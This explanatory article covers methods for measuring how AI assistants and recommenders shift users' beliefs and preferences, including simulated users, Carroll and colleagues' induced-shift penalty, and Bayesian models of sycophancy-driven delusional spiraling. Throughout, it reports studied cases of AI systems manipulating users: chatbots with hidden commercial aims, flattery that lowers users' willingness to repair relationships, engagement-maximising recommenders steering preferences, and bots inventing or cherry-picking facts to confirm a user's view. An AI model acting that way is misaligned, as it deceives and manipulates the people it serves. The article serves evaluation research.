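# Simulated users as test subjects for AI assistants that change what people believe and want

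## What a preference-shift evaluation measures and why it uses simulated users

A preference-shift evaluation tests how much an AI assistant changes what its users believe, want or do. Testers let the assistant talk with many users, record what those users believe, want or do afterward, and compare them with similar users who did something else, such as reading a neutral text. The users are often simulated users, which are programs that take a person's place in the conversation. The method grew out of research on recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post in a feed, and researchers now apply it to chatbots.

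*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK choose from everyday queries to bring to a chatbot, such as "Should I start investing?" Before chatting, people who chose that question rated, from 0 to 100, a statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. They rated it again after five to ten exchanges with the chatbot. Some of the chatbots had hidden instructions to serve a commercial interest. If a user's rating rises from 35 to 60 and the user leaves happy, we still need to ask whether the chatbot served that user well.

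The move towards risk isn't enough to answer the question. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compared a chatbot's recommendations with survey respondents' existing behaviour, and found that following the advice would put more of them into diversified shares and give them larger savings buffers. Both changes agree with the standard economic theory of saving over a lifetime. A cautious person with everything in cash might be better off at 60 than at 35, but a person with debts and no savings probably wouldn't be.

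### Why the user's satisfaction cannot settle it

Asking the user does not settle the question, because the user who answers is the one at 60, whom the chatbot helped to produce. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health achieves that better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

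In their other example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. He values each showing at −100 before the change and at +100 after it. Ten showings in a row total +800 if each is counted at the value Bob gives it at the time, and −1,000 if all ten are valued by his original preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap in a simulated feed, where the same recommender scored 7.49 by its users' current preferences and −0.08 by their initial ones.

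Scoring everything by users' original preferences also has problems. If Bob arrives as a believer, the best policy under that rule is to keep him one, even though people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, such as learning what inflation does to cash. The 2024 paper compares eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. Each either rewards influence that people would object to or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the deeper concern that if people partly construct their preferences during the interaction, the system helps produce the signals its developers use to judge it. A preference-shift evaluation therefore measures how far users' preferences moved, and judging whether that change is good or bad takes a separate argument.

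Experiments with people suggest that the problem occurs in practice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Some of them talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which flattered and agreed with them. Those people came away about 25% surer that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a small laboratory study of 64 people, participants were likewise more satisfied with an extroverted adviser that gave them worse advice.

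Ratings catch some harm, but only the kind that users notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values drew far fewer thumbs-up than average, and these users often voiced regret ("it wasn't me"). Conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief drew more than average, as one would expect if people can't see their own false beliefs. Ratings are therefore least useful when an assistant has changed what the user thinks is true.

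Users can also rate assistants differently even when the measured shifts are similar. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four chatbots. People found the chatbot instructed to put accuracy first less satisfying and less respectful than the others, but the study detected no difference in how often people changed their opinions. With about 50 people per chatbot, it could have missed a modest difference. Even so, the satisfaction scores alone could not have shown how opinions changed.

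All this matters more because training reinforces whatever pleases users in the moment. Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then tune the model into an assistant. In Sharma and colleagues' account, human feedback is central to this step. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use those predictions to train the assistant further.

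### Belief, preference and behaviour

An assistant can move a user in at least three ways, by changing their beliefs, preferences or behaviour. A belief is how strongly the user accepts a statement, such as that shares beat cash over twenty years. A preference is what the user wants or would choose, such as a chance of a large gain over a small safe one. Behaviour is what the user then does with real money. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a resident deciding whether to back a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince the resident that the forest is scrubland, or press the resident into ranking economic growth above nature. It could also draft a public comment that misstates the resident's position, without changing the resident's beliefs or values.

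Measures in real studies rarely separate beliefs from preferences so clearly. The investing statement in *The Hidden Puppet Master* contains the word "beneficial", so a user's rating could rise because they learned a new fact or because they became more willing to take risks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 people, came closer to separating belief from behaviour. In its finance task, participants split an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a safe fund and a risky one, both before and after a chat in which the model argued for one of the funds. Their goal was to make the most profit over five years. Afterwards they could keep a small cash bonus or stake it on the strategy they had just chosen.

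Measuring these outcomes separately matters because one can be a poor predictor of another. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots urge 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions, and measured both attitudes and signatures. In one study, the effect on attitudes had almost no correlation with the effect on signing across 15 versions of the chatbot (r = 0.05). In the other, the correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18. Fifteen and eight data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. But supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, which is evidence against using attitude change as a proxy for action.

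### The induced shift

Whichever outcome the tester picks, the quantity of interest is the part of the change that the assistant caused. This is the induced shift:

induced shift = average final state with the assistant − average final state under the baseline

The baseline is whatever the comparison users do instead of talking to the chatbot. Say 200 people start at an average of 40 on the investing statement. Half talk to the chatbot and end at 58. The other half read a neutral article about investing and end at 49. The chatbot group rises by 18 points, but the induced shift is 9, because the comparison group rises by 9 points without the chatbot.

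A before-and-after difference would attribute all 18 to the chatbot. Some of that may come from the news that week, or from thinking about the question for ten minutes. Another part may not be a change of mind. Health researchers call it response shift when a rating moves more or less than the thing it is supposed to measure. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then has a kidney stone, and now rates the same back pain at 3. The paper also describes a 1979 study of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they said the course had been beneficial. The researchers' explanation was that the course had changed what participants counted as dogmatic.

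A baseline removes the influences that both groups share, but not a response shift that only the chatbot causes. If the chatbot talks for five minutes about people who gamble their pensions on a single stock, a user may start to describe a fairly bold portfolio as cautious. This is another reason to measure what users do as well as how they rate themselves.

The subtraction is meaningful only if the two groups are alike. Researchers usually achieve this with a randomised experiment, which assigns people to conditions by chance. With enough people, the groups start out about equal in age, wealth, temperament and everything else, so the condition is the only likely cause of a difference at the end. Researchers call the average difference a treatment effect, and an induced shift is a treatment effect in which the treatment is the assistant. In the petition experiments, the comparison group also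 chatted with an AI, but on a neutral, non-political topic. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found a treatment effect of 19.7 percentage points on signing.

The result of the formula depends on the baseline, and a persuasive baseline makes the assistant look weaker. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group information cards that argued for one side. The cards worked unusually well in the health task, which may partly explain why the chatbot had its smallest measured effect there. The formula also averages across people, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Across all the chats in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, some with harmful hidden aims and some with helpful ones, the median shift was near zero, but the average size of a shift, ignoring direction, was nearly 16 points on the 100-point scale.

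### The case for simulating, and what only people can provide

The users in the formula don't have to be human, so a language model can play the user as well as the assistant. The tester writes a persona, which describes a particular person for the model to play, such as a 34-year-old nurse with $8,000 in savings who thinks the stock market is a casino. The model chats with the assistant in that role and then answers the 0-to-100 question. A model used this way is a prompted simulated user. Other simulated users run on equations for how beliefs or preferences change, without a language model.

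The most obvious reasons to use simulated users are cost and scale. *MatrAIx* (2026) calls human evaluation costly, slow and difficult to scale, and offers 8.3 billion persona records, each built from a scheme of 1,290 characteristics. Its developers ran 18,189 trials with simulated users on eight tasks. However, if one language model plays all the personas, they share its habits, so their responses are not independent. Simulated users also make it practical to test every version of an assistant before release. Developers can recruit people before release too, and the manipulation results in Google's documentation for Gemini 3 are based on Akbulut and colleagues' methods. But they would have to recruit again for each new version, while a simulated population is ready the same afternoon.

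A simulation also lets a tester start the same simulated nurse twice, once with the assistant and once with the baseline. A human study can't do this, because nobody can undo a conversation to see how the same person would have fared without it. Testers can compare assistants in the same way. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses one language model, with the same instructions and settings, to play the user against every assistant it tests. The repetition is not exact, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs can diverge by chance. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) raises the subtler problem that a simulated experiment can behave like an observational study, where the groups differ in more than the treatment. If a persona leaves out politics or income, the model has to fill the gap, and it may do so differently depending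 on the conversation.

The tester also knows the true preferences of a simulated user built from equations. Nobody directly observes the true preferences of real people, and Carroll and colleagues gave this as a main reason for testing their 2022 method in simulation.

Experiments on people can also harm them. Akbulut and colleagues hold that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, so the investors in their study handled imaginary money and small bonuses. Shen and colleagues left out high-stakes situations to protect participants, and they warn that their data may understate manipulation where more is at stake. Human experiments are therefore weakest on the cases people worry about most. With simulated users, researchers can test such cases, such as a nurse losing her savings, thousands of times without anyone losing real money.

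No person's mind changes in a simulation. When a language model playing the nurse answers "62", that is a number such a nurse might give. Only human studies show whether she would give it, whether she would back it with money, and whether the change lasts until next month. Human studies also reveal differences that testers may not think to build into a simulation. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or the US. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, note that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about people. They treat exploring ideas and confirming an effect as separate uses with different requirements, and they see promise in estimating effects by combining simulated answers with some human data.

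### Two doubts

Simulated users may be more or less malleable than real ones, meaning that the same influence may move them by a different amount. If the simulated nurse shifts by 30 points where real nurses shift by 5, the evaluation will make a harmless assistant look dangerous, and if she barely moves, it will miss a dangerous one. Ranking assistants against each other doesn't solve this, because simulated users might be oversensitive to one style of argument and unresponsive to another. There are reasons to suspect a mismatch. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) found one that pushed back as often when the assistant endorsed its position as when the assistant challenged it. The direction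 of the error is also unclear. When Shen and colleagues had language models predict how far their human participants had moved, GPT-4o guessed slightly too low on average and Llama 3.1 slightly too high.

The other doubt is that the evaluation may be circular, returning only what its designers put in. They decide how simulated users respond to influence, and if their equations make preferences drift towards whatever a feed shows, the simulation will find that feeds change preferences. Carroll and colleagues say they chose their 2022 set-up so that a recommender trained for long-term engagement would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting has this property. Prompted simulated users have no such equations, but their instructions can also shape the result. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the simulated user follows a persona, a hidden adversarial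 goal and probing instructions derived from the benchmark's own metrics. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about persuasion, much of it fiction and folk psychology. A simulated nurse who becomes keener on shares after a friendly chat may be responding as a real nurse would, or only as characters in such stories usually do.

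## Estimating and penalizing preference shifts in recommender systems

A company that wants to know how a new recommender will affect its users can study its logs, but those only record what its old recommenders did. It can release the new one to some real users, but then it would find any harm only after it had happened. The remaining option is to simulate users, and before 2022 researchers mostly wrote the simulated users' behaviour by hand. For example, *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) trained a recommender on about a million film ratings, then ran it on simulated viewers that followed simple rules, such as liking everything or preferring popular films. Viewers with a stronger taste for popular films ended up watching more of them. We learn something about the recommender from this, but the researchers had to specify the viewers' tastes themselves.

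In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues tried to learn from logs how preferences change. They proposed predicting the shifts a recommender would cause before its release, comparing them with shifts that seem safe, and training the recommender to keep the shifts it causes close to the safe ones. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a mathematical analysis of the same problem, contrasts learning from logs with borrowing a ready-made model of how opinions move.

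### From clicks to preferences

At each step the recommender shows the user a slate, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. The method describes each item by a vector x (a list of numbers) and the user's preferences at time t by a vector u<sub>t</sub> of the same length. The item's value to the user is the dot product of the two, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

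value = u<sub>t</sub> · x<sub>t</sub>

In the paper's experiments, preferences and items are two-dimensional vectors of length 1, so each can be described as a direction on a circle. The value of an item to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. For a user whose preference points to 130°, an item at 130° has a value of 1, an item at 80° has a value of 0.64, and an item at 270° has a value of −0.77.

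Logs contain slates and clicks but no preferences, so the method needs a rule that links the two. The paper uses the conditional logit, a standard choice rule:

probability of picking x ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e<sup>β u<sub>t</sub> · x</sup>

The number β sets how reliably users pick what they like. Suppose half the items in a slate are worth 1 to the user and the other half are worth 0.5. The user picks one of the better items 62% of the time when β = 1 and 88% of the time when β = 4.

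The whole method depends on the assumption that this rule is known. Carroll and colleagues argue that the assumption is almost necessary. If a user's clicks become more scattered, their tastes may have broadened, or they may just be paying less attention, and clicks alone can't show which. Some algorithms learn hidden states and their link to observations together, but the one they consider requires the hidden state to change linearly and to have a known number of dimensions, and neither is plausible for people. They also point out that earlier work on preference shifts made a stronger assumption, that the complete equations for how users change are known.

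This is fair, but a wrong choice rule could badly distort the preference estimates. Many people click on posts that infuriate them. Under the conditional logit, each of those clicks counts as evidence of liking, so the method would report a growing taste for outrage in someone who hates it. The paper does test a wrong rule, and the estimates stayed close to the best achievable. However, the test changed only the values of β and kept the formula, so it doesn't cover people who click on posts that anger them. The wrong rule also predicted clicks less well, so engineers can compare candidate rules by how well they predict real clicks. This comparison has limits because, as the paper acknowledges, different preferences can produce exactly the same clicks.

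### Simulating a recommender that nobody has released

With the choice rule fixed, the researchers train a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on past sequences of slates and clicks. The network outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences, which the choice rule converts into probabilities for the next click. Training adjusts the network until those probabilities match users' actual clicks, without using any data on their true preferences.

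To forecast what a new recommender would do to a user, the method repeats a short loop:

1. The network takes the user's history and estimates their current preferences.
2. The new recommender takes the same history and produces a slate.
3. The program draws a click at random, using the probabilities that the estimated preferences and the choice rule give for that slate.
4. The slate and the click join the history, and the loop starts again.

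Running the loop many times and averaging the results gives a forecast of how preferences will change. After a few rounds, though, the new recommender may have produced histories unlike anything in the logs, and the network's predictions for those histories are unreliable. The paper suggests that real platforms may have logs from many different recommenders, which would reduce this risk.

A forecast of this kind also starts from users whom the old recommender has already changed. If a feed has pushed someone to an extreme over two years, a forecast that starts today will miss most of the damage. The paper therefore adds a second procedure that estimates a user's starting preferences from their later clicks, then predicts how those preferences would have changed under a different recommender. This procedure's estimates were somewhat worse than the forecasts because the starting preferences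 are themselves estimated.

### Measuring a shift against a "safe" one

A forecast of a preference shift doesn't show whether the shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues name some shifts that they trust and flag large departures from them, which avoids having to define bad shifts. They accept that this will sometimes penalise a harmless recommender.

Their simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences, u<sub>0</sub>, which makes any change suspect. They call this very crude, since people change their minds all the time without a recommender. The other baseline is meant to account for that ordinary change. Ideally, it would be how a person's preferences would change if they could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can collect such data, so they instead use the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that shows items at random.

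The distance between a recommender's shift and a safe one is:

D = Σ<sub>t</sub> E[x<sub>t</sub> · u<sub>t</sub> − x<sub>t</sub> · u<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup>]

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the item the user picked at time t under the recommender being tested, u<sub>t</sub> is what the user wants at that time, and u<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup> is what they would have wanted under the baseline. E is the average over users and chance. The formula adds up the value of the items the user picked, judged by their actual preferences, and subtracts the value of the same items judged by the preferences they would have had under the baseline.

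D measures whether the recommender's choices look good only to the user's new self, which it helped to create. Despite the name, it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If a user moves from 130° to 80° and the recommender serves an item at 105°, halfway between, the item is worth 0.91 to both the old self and the new one, so D is zero although the user has moved by 50°. If the recommender serves an item at 130° instead, the item is worth 1 to the old self and 0.64 to the new one, and D is −0.36.

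*Constructive Alignment* proposes a more literal measure. At each step, it computes the distance between users' average preferences under the AI system and under a baseline, then limits both the distance at any step and the total. This measure would detect the 50° move regardless of which items the user saw. But because it compares averages, a system that pushed half its users left and half right could stay within both limits. The proposal is a formal sketch, and the paper reports no experiment.

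Carroll and colleagues subtract both of their distances from the usual goal of engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Because D is itself a difference between two engagement scores, the terms can be collected:

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × value to the current self + ν₁ × value to the initial self + ν₂ × value to the random-feed self

In the experiments, the valuations of all three versions of the user get equal weight (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3), so the recommender does best by serving items that all three would value. The "penalty" includes no term for preference shifts themselves.

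### The test on artificial users

To check any of this, the researchers needed users whose true preferences they knew, so they simulated them. These ground-truth users follow an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Someone whose feed is full of cooking videos has a reason to start liking cooking, because they would then enjoy the feed more. The model gives a weight of 0.9 to the value of upcoming items under the user's present tastes and 0.1 to their value under the new tastes. Users also exaggerate the imbalances in their current feed when predicting what they will see later. If one kind of item is twice as common as another today, they expect it to be eight times as common from now on.

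The users start with preferences around 130°. β, which sets how predictably they choose, varies around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Under a random feed, most users drift towards the nearby peak at 80°. A recommender can get more engagement from users near 270° because they choose very predictably, so one that plans ahead has an incentive to move users there, almost to the other side of the circle.

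The dataset contains 10,000 trajectories, each a sequence of ten slates and ten clicks. The transformer trained on 7,500 of them and predicted preferences in the other 2,500 almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true equations. It also forecast how the population's preferences would drift under the random feed, although no recommender in the data was exactly that one. This test was easy because half of the data came from a recommender that showed the random feed's slate 80% of the time, so about 40% of all the logged slates were what the random feed would have shown. A commercial platform's logs would have nothing like that much overlap with a random feed.

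The main results don't involve the transformer. In this setup, which the paper calls oracle evaluation, the researchers trained the recommenders directly on the ground-truth users and scored them with the exact calculation. They compared a myopic recommender, which maximises only the value of the next click, with one trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that maximises the total value over many steps. They tested each with and without the penalty. The scores below are totals per trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

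| Clicked items valued by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning easily scores highest on engagement, the only measure most companies would look at. But the items its users clicked on had almost no value under their initial preferences, so its distance from those preferences is 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57. With the penalty, the distance is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, meaning that the clicked items suited users' initial preferences slightly better than their current ones. That isn't obviously ideal either, because a user who has changed for their own reasons would find such a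 feed a little out of date. The penalty also reduces the distance from users' preferences under a random feed, from 8.58 to 0.71.

The paper describes the penalty as slightly lowering engagement, which seems to understate the drop. Engagement falls about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which puts the penalised system below the plain myopic recommender. A company that switched to reinforcement learning to raise engagement would lose the whole gain by adding the penalty. The penalised recommenders were trained on the sum in the bottom row, so their high sums mainly show that the training worked. The paper's plots are better evidence, because they show preferences staying closer to both baselines under the penalised system. When the researchers replaced the exact calculation with the transformer, the scores changed but the recommenders ranked in the same order.

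Using a short-sighted recommender instead of the penalty does less harm here than using a far-sighted one, but the distance from initial preferences is still 3.72. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues found more generally that a short horizon removes some incentives to influence people and leaves others in place. For instance, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is rewarded only from the third showing on, so a system that looks one step ahead would leave him alone. The same system would serve clickbait, because the reward is immediate and the loss of trust comes later.

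The simulation shows that the failure is possible and that the penalty can reduce it when the user's equations are known. It doesn't show how often real feeds manipulate users, because the researchers put the reward for manipulation at 270° themselves. Real users would also be harder to model. The simulated users have beliefs only about what their feed will contain, but the researchers expect real preference changes to depend on beliefs about the world too, and modeling them to require much more data. The paper also treats whatever explains the next click as a preference, which is a poor description of what someone wants from the next ten years.

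### Is a random feed natural?

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested a random feed on an Indian video app similar to TikTok. The experiment replaced the personalised feed with random posts for 2 million users, while 6 million others kept the normal feed. Over a month, the random feed reduced time spent on the app by 35% and the number of toxic posts users saw, meaning posts that attacked India's Muslim minority, by 27% on average. Exposure roughly halved among users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, but it rose among those who had seen the least, to about 13 posts a month compared with 10 for similar users on the normal feed.

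So a random feed is itself a treatment. It pulls everyone towards the platform's average content, and if that content is nasty, the "natural" preferences in the 2022 method are those of someone regularly shown nasty content. It also drives people away. The most affected users in the Indian experiment moved to other apps, where other algorithms chose what they saw. The artificial users had to pick something from every slate and could not leave.

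Afterwards, the two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable in a survey precise enough to rule out a difference of about five percentage points. Kalra concludes that people's tastes are hard to change. Users on the random feed shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, and in the model fitted to the data, a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. If most users are like this, a simulator in which ten slates can move someone across the circle greatly exaggerates the effect of feeds. But a month is short, and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, 2026) reports that seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed, compared with a chronological one, moved US users' political opinions in a conservative direction, though with no detectable change in partisanship. First exposure to the algorithm also had lasting effects on attitudes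 and on which accounts people followed. This is a problem for any baseline that relies on switching the algorithm off, because the algorithm has already changed the people being measured.

Even a perfect version of the natural baseline would be flawed in principle, as the 2024 paper illustrates with a man called Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he never acts on it, and he would hate the life if he did. An assistant that serves his initial preferences, the other 2022 baseline, will push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable. An assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without it will do the same, because left alone he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. The natural baseline also gives a system no credit for improving a person's preferences. If those preferences would have become worse without the system, the worse preferences are the standard it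 is judged by.

### Later work with real data

Several later projects use parts of the method, usually the learned simulator. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) comes closest to real users. It fits a model with six adjustable parameters to retweets of politicians and news outlets on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model describes what people see and another what they retweet, much as the 2022 method separates the slate from the choice. In every month except March 2020, when Covid hit Italy, the model described the next month's retweets better than repeating the previous month's did. When the researchers simulated a chronological feed, the simulated users retweeted a little less, spread their attention over more sources, and formed less separate audiences.

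The model does this by leaving out hidden preferences. The 2022 paper had noted that measuring behaviour alone would avoid the need for a choice rule but lose the underlying preferences. The model bases the tie between a user and a source on the previous month's retweets, and if there were none, it gives the user no chance of retweeting that source in the current month. It therefore can't represent someone acquiring a taste for a newspaper they had never shared, which is the kind of change a preference-shift evaluation is meant to detect. The check against data also covers only the feed that Twitter actually ran.

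Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model users' interests as changing over time and look for recommendations that balance clicks against harmful content. They tested their recommender on a semi-synthetic film-recommendation problem, which starts from real data and then uses their equations to simulate how interests evolve. There, it got more clicks with less harm than the alternatives.

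The kind of simulator that Carroll and colleagues wanted for restraining a recommender can also be used to train one to be more engaging. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a model to predict how users will react to content, then uses its predictions as the reward for training a language-model agent. When the researchers edited a user's history, for instance by turning five-star ratings into one-star ratings, the predicted reactions changed accordingly. The agent earned the highest total reward of the systems compared, but the learned model computed that reward, and the paper describes the model as a stand-in for a reward, not a perfect predictor of human behaviour.

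None of these projects includes the test the 2022 method most needs, which is to infer people's hidden preferences from real logs and then ask those people whether the inference was right.

### From slates to conversation

A conversational assistant doesn't give users a slate to choose from, so the choice rule no longer applies. A click is informative because we know what else was on offer. When a user writes "ok, tell me more about index funds", there's no list of the messages they decided not to send, and so no simple formula for inferring what they want from the message. The recommenders in the 2022 experiments chose among six kinds of slate, while an assistant can produce any text. It also isn't clear what the preference vector should contain. The features of films suggest what to include for a film recommender, but for a nurse with $8,000 in savings, the tester has to decide in advance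 whether to track her appetite for risk, her trust in banks or something else, and will miss changes in anything they don't track.

The random baseline also fails for assistants, because random replies are gibberish, whereas a random feed is still usable. The 2024 paper compares the system with one that does nothing, but acknowledges that "nothing" can be hard to define in practice. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education the comparison might be with a human tutor.

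Conversation makes preferences easier to measure in one respect, because the tester can ask the user to rate a statement before and after the chat. The evaluation then doesn't need to assume a choice rule to infer preferences from clicks, but it does need to assume that the rating reflects something the user already had in mind. *Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of research suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the wording of the question affects the result. Asking may therefore influence the preferences being measured, whereas reading clicks does not.

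The case for penalizing shifts is also weaker for assistants than for feeds, because many people go to a tutor or a therapist to change what they want, while few open a video app for that reason. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences he had at the start. If he approved of his unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them by himself. A penalty for moving away from his initial preferences would also push the chatbot to encourage those patterns.

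## Simulated users with explicit beliefs

Carroll and colleagues had to infer what their simulated users wanted from what the users clicked on. Another approach is to store a simulated user's beliefs as numbers and write down the rule that changes them. A tester can then look up how strongly the user accepts a statement at any point in a conversation and work out why that changed. The designer has to choose the rule, though, and two models from 2026 use very different ones. In one, the user is a perfect reasoner with a single belief, while in the other the user has several connected beliefs and reads arguments in ordinary English.

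### A perfect reasoner and a flattering bot

In 2025, newspapers reported on people who became dangerously sure of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. One of them, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether flattery alone could cause such beliefs in someone who reasons without error.

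Their simulated user is unsure about one fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe, but she starts at 50%. She is a Bayesian, which means that she weighs each piece of evidence by how much likelier it would be if one answer were true than if the other were. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
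2. The bot privately draws two facts, like two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it flatters, reporting whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
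4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the bot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Suppose a simulated user mentions doubts about the flu shot. The bot has two headlines, one about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and one about a child who had a severe allergic reaction. A flattering bot reports the allergic reaction, or claims that the study did find a link. Either report is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 against 2/5), so it multiplies her odds by 1.5 and raises her belief in the danger from 50% to 60%. A report pointing the other way would exactly undo this, so her belief depends only on how many more reports she has heard for the false view than against it. Twelve more reports for it than against it multiply her odds by about 130 and raise her belief to 99.2%. The paper counts a conversation as a catastrophic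 spiral if she reaches 99% within 100 rounds.

At 60% she voices her fear more often, so the bot supports it more often, even though it does not aim to mislead her. If the bot flatters half the time, a user who is more than 60% sure of the false view hears more reports for it than against it, and tends to become more sure. If it flatters less than one time in six, there is no such tipping point, because even a user who is certain of the false view hears more evidence against it than for it. She can then reach 99% only through a run of bad luck.

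Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial bot (π = 0), where their calculated chance is below 0.8%. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) rebuilt the model with 50 rounds instead of 100 and found rates of 44.5% at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1. The model's rules imply a rate of about 31% at π = 0.5.

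To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, the researchers also ran a bot that makes up reports without regard to the user's opinion. It caused significantly fewer spirals at every value of π above zero. At π = 1, its reports are effectively coin tosses, which would make about 23% of users 99% confident in the false claim within 100 rounds, compared with half of users for the always-flattering bot.

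It is hard to say how much flattery is realistic. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements by Fanous and colleagues (2025) for an order-of-magnitude estimate of π, 50% to 70% for leading chatbots. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite two figures from the same work: sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, and a switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one, after the user disagreed, in 14.7%. Neither figure measures exactly what π represents, and the model's predictions at 0.15 and at 0.6 are very different. The starting belief and the strength of the evidence are also arbitrary. Chandra and colleagues report that changing them shifts all the rates but not the pattern, so the pattern deserves more trust than any single percentage.

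With the always-flattering bot, opposite shifts cancel out completely. Half the users end up sure that vaccines are dangerous and half sure that they are safe, so the average belief is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove this for a similar model, in which the user draws a hypothesis from her beliefs and the bot supplies examples that the hypothesis would predict. Across many users, those examples are exactly what the users expected to see, so the average belief doesn't move while each individual grows more certain. The always-flattering bot has an induced shift of zero compared with no conversation, but it leaves users' average belief in the truth more than 45 points lower than an impartial bot, which teaches nearly everyone the truth. An evaluation of this kind therefore needs to report the spread of final beliefs as well as their average.

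### Truthful bots and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues also tested whether spirals would stop if the bot couldn't make things up. This bot reports only true facts but still chooses which of two to report. If the user has just voiced her fear of vaccines, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. Spirals still became more common as π rose, and the increase was again significant from π = 0.1.

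Stopping the bot from inventing facts still prevents most spirals, however. When the user voices the true view, the same cherry-picking confirms it 84% of the time. Even a bot that always flatters her pushes her towards the false view only once she is about 71% sure of it. The rules imply that about 15% of conversations end in a spiral, compared with 50% when the bot can invent facts.

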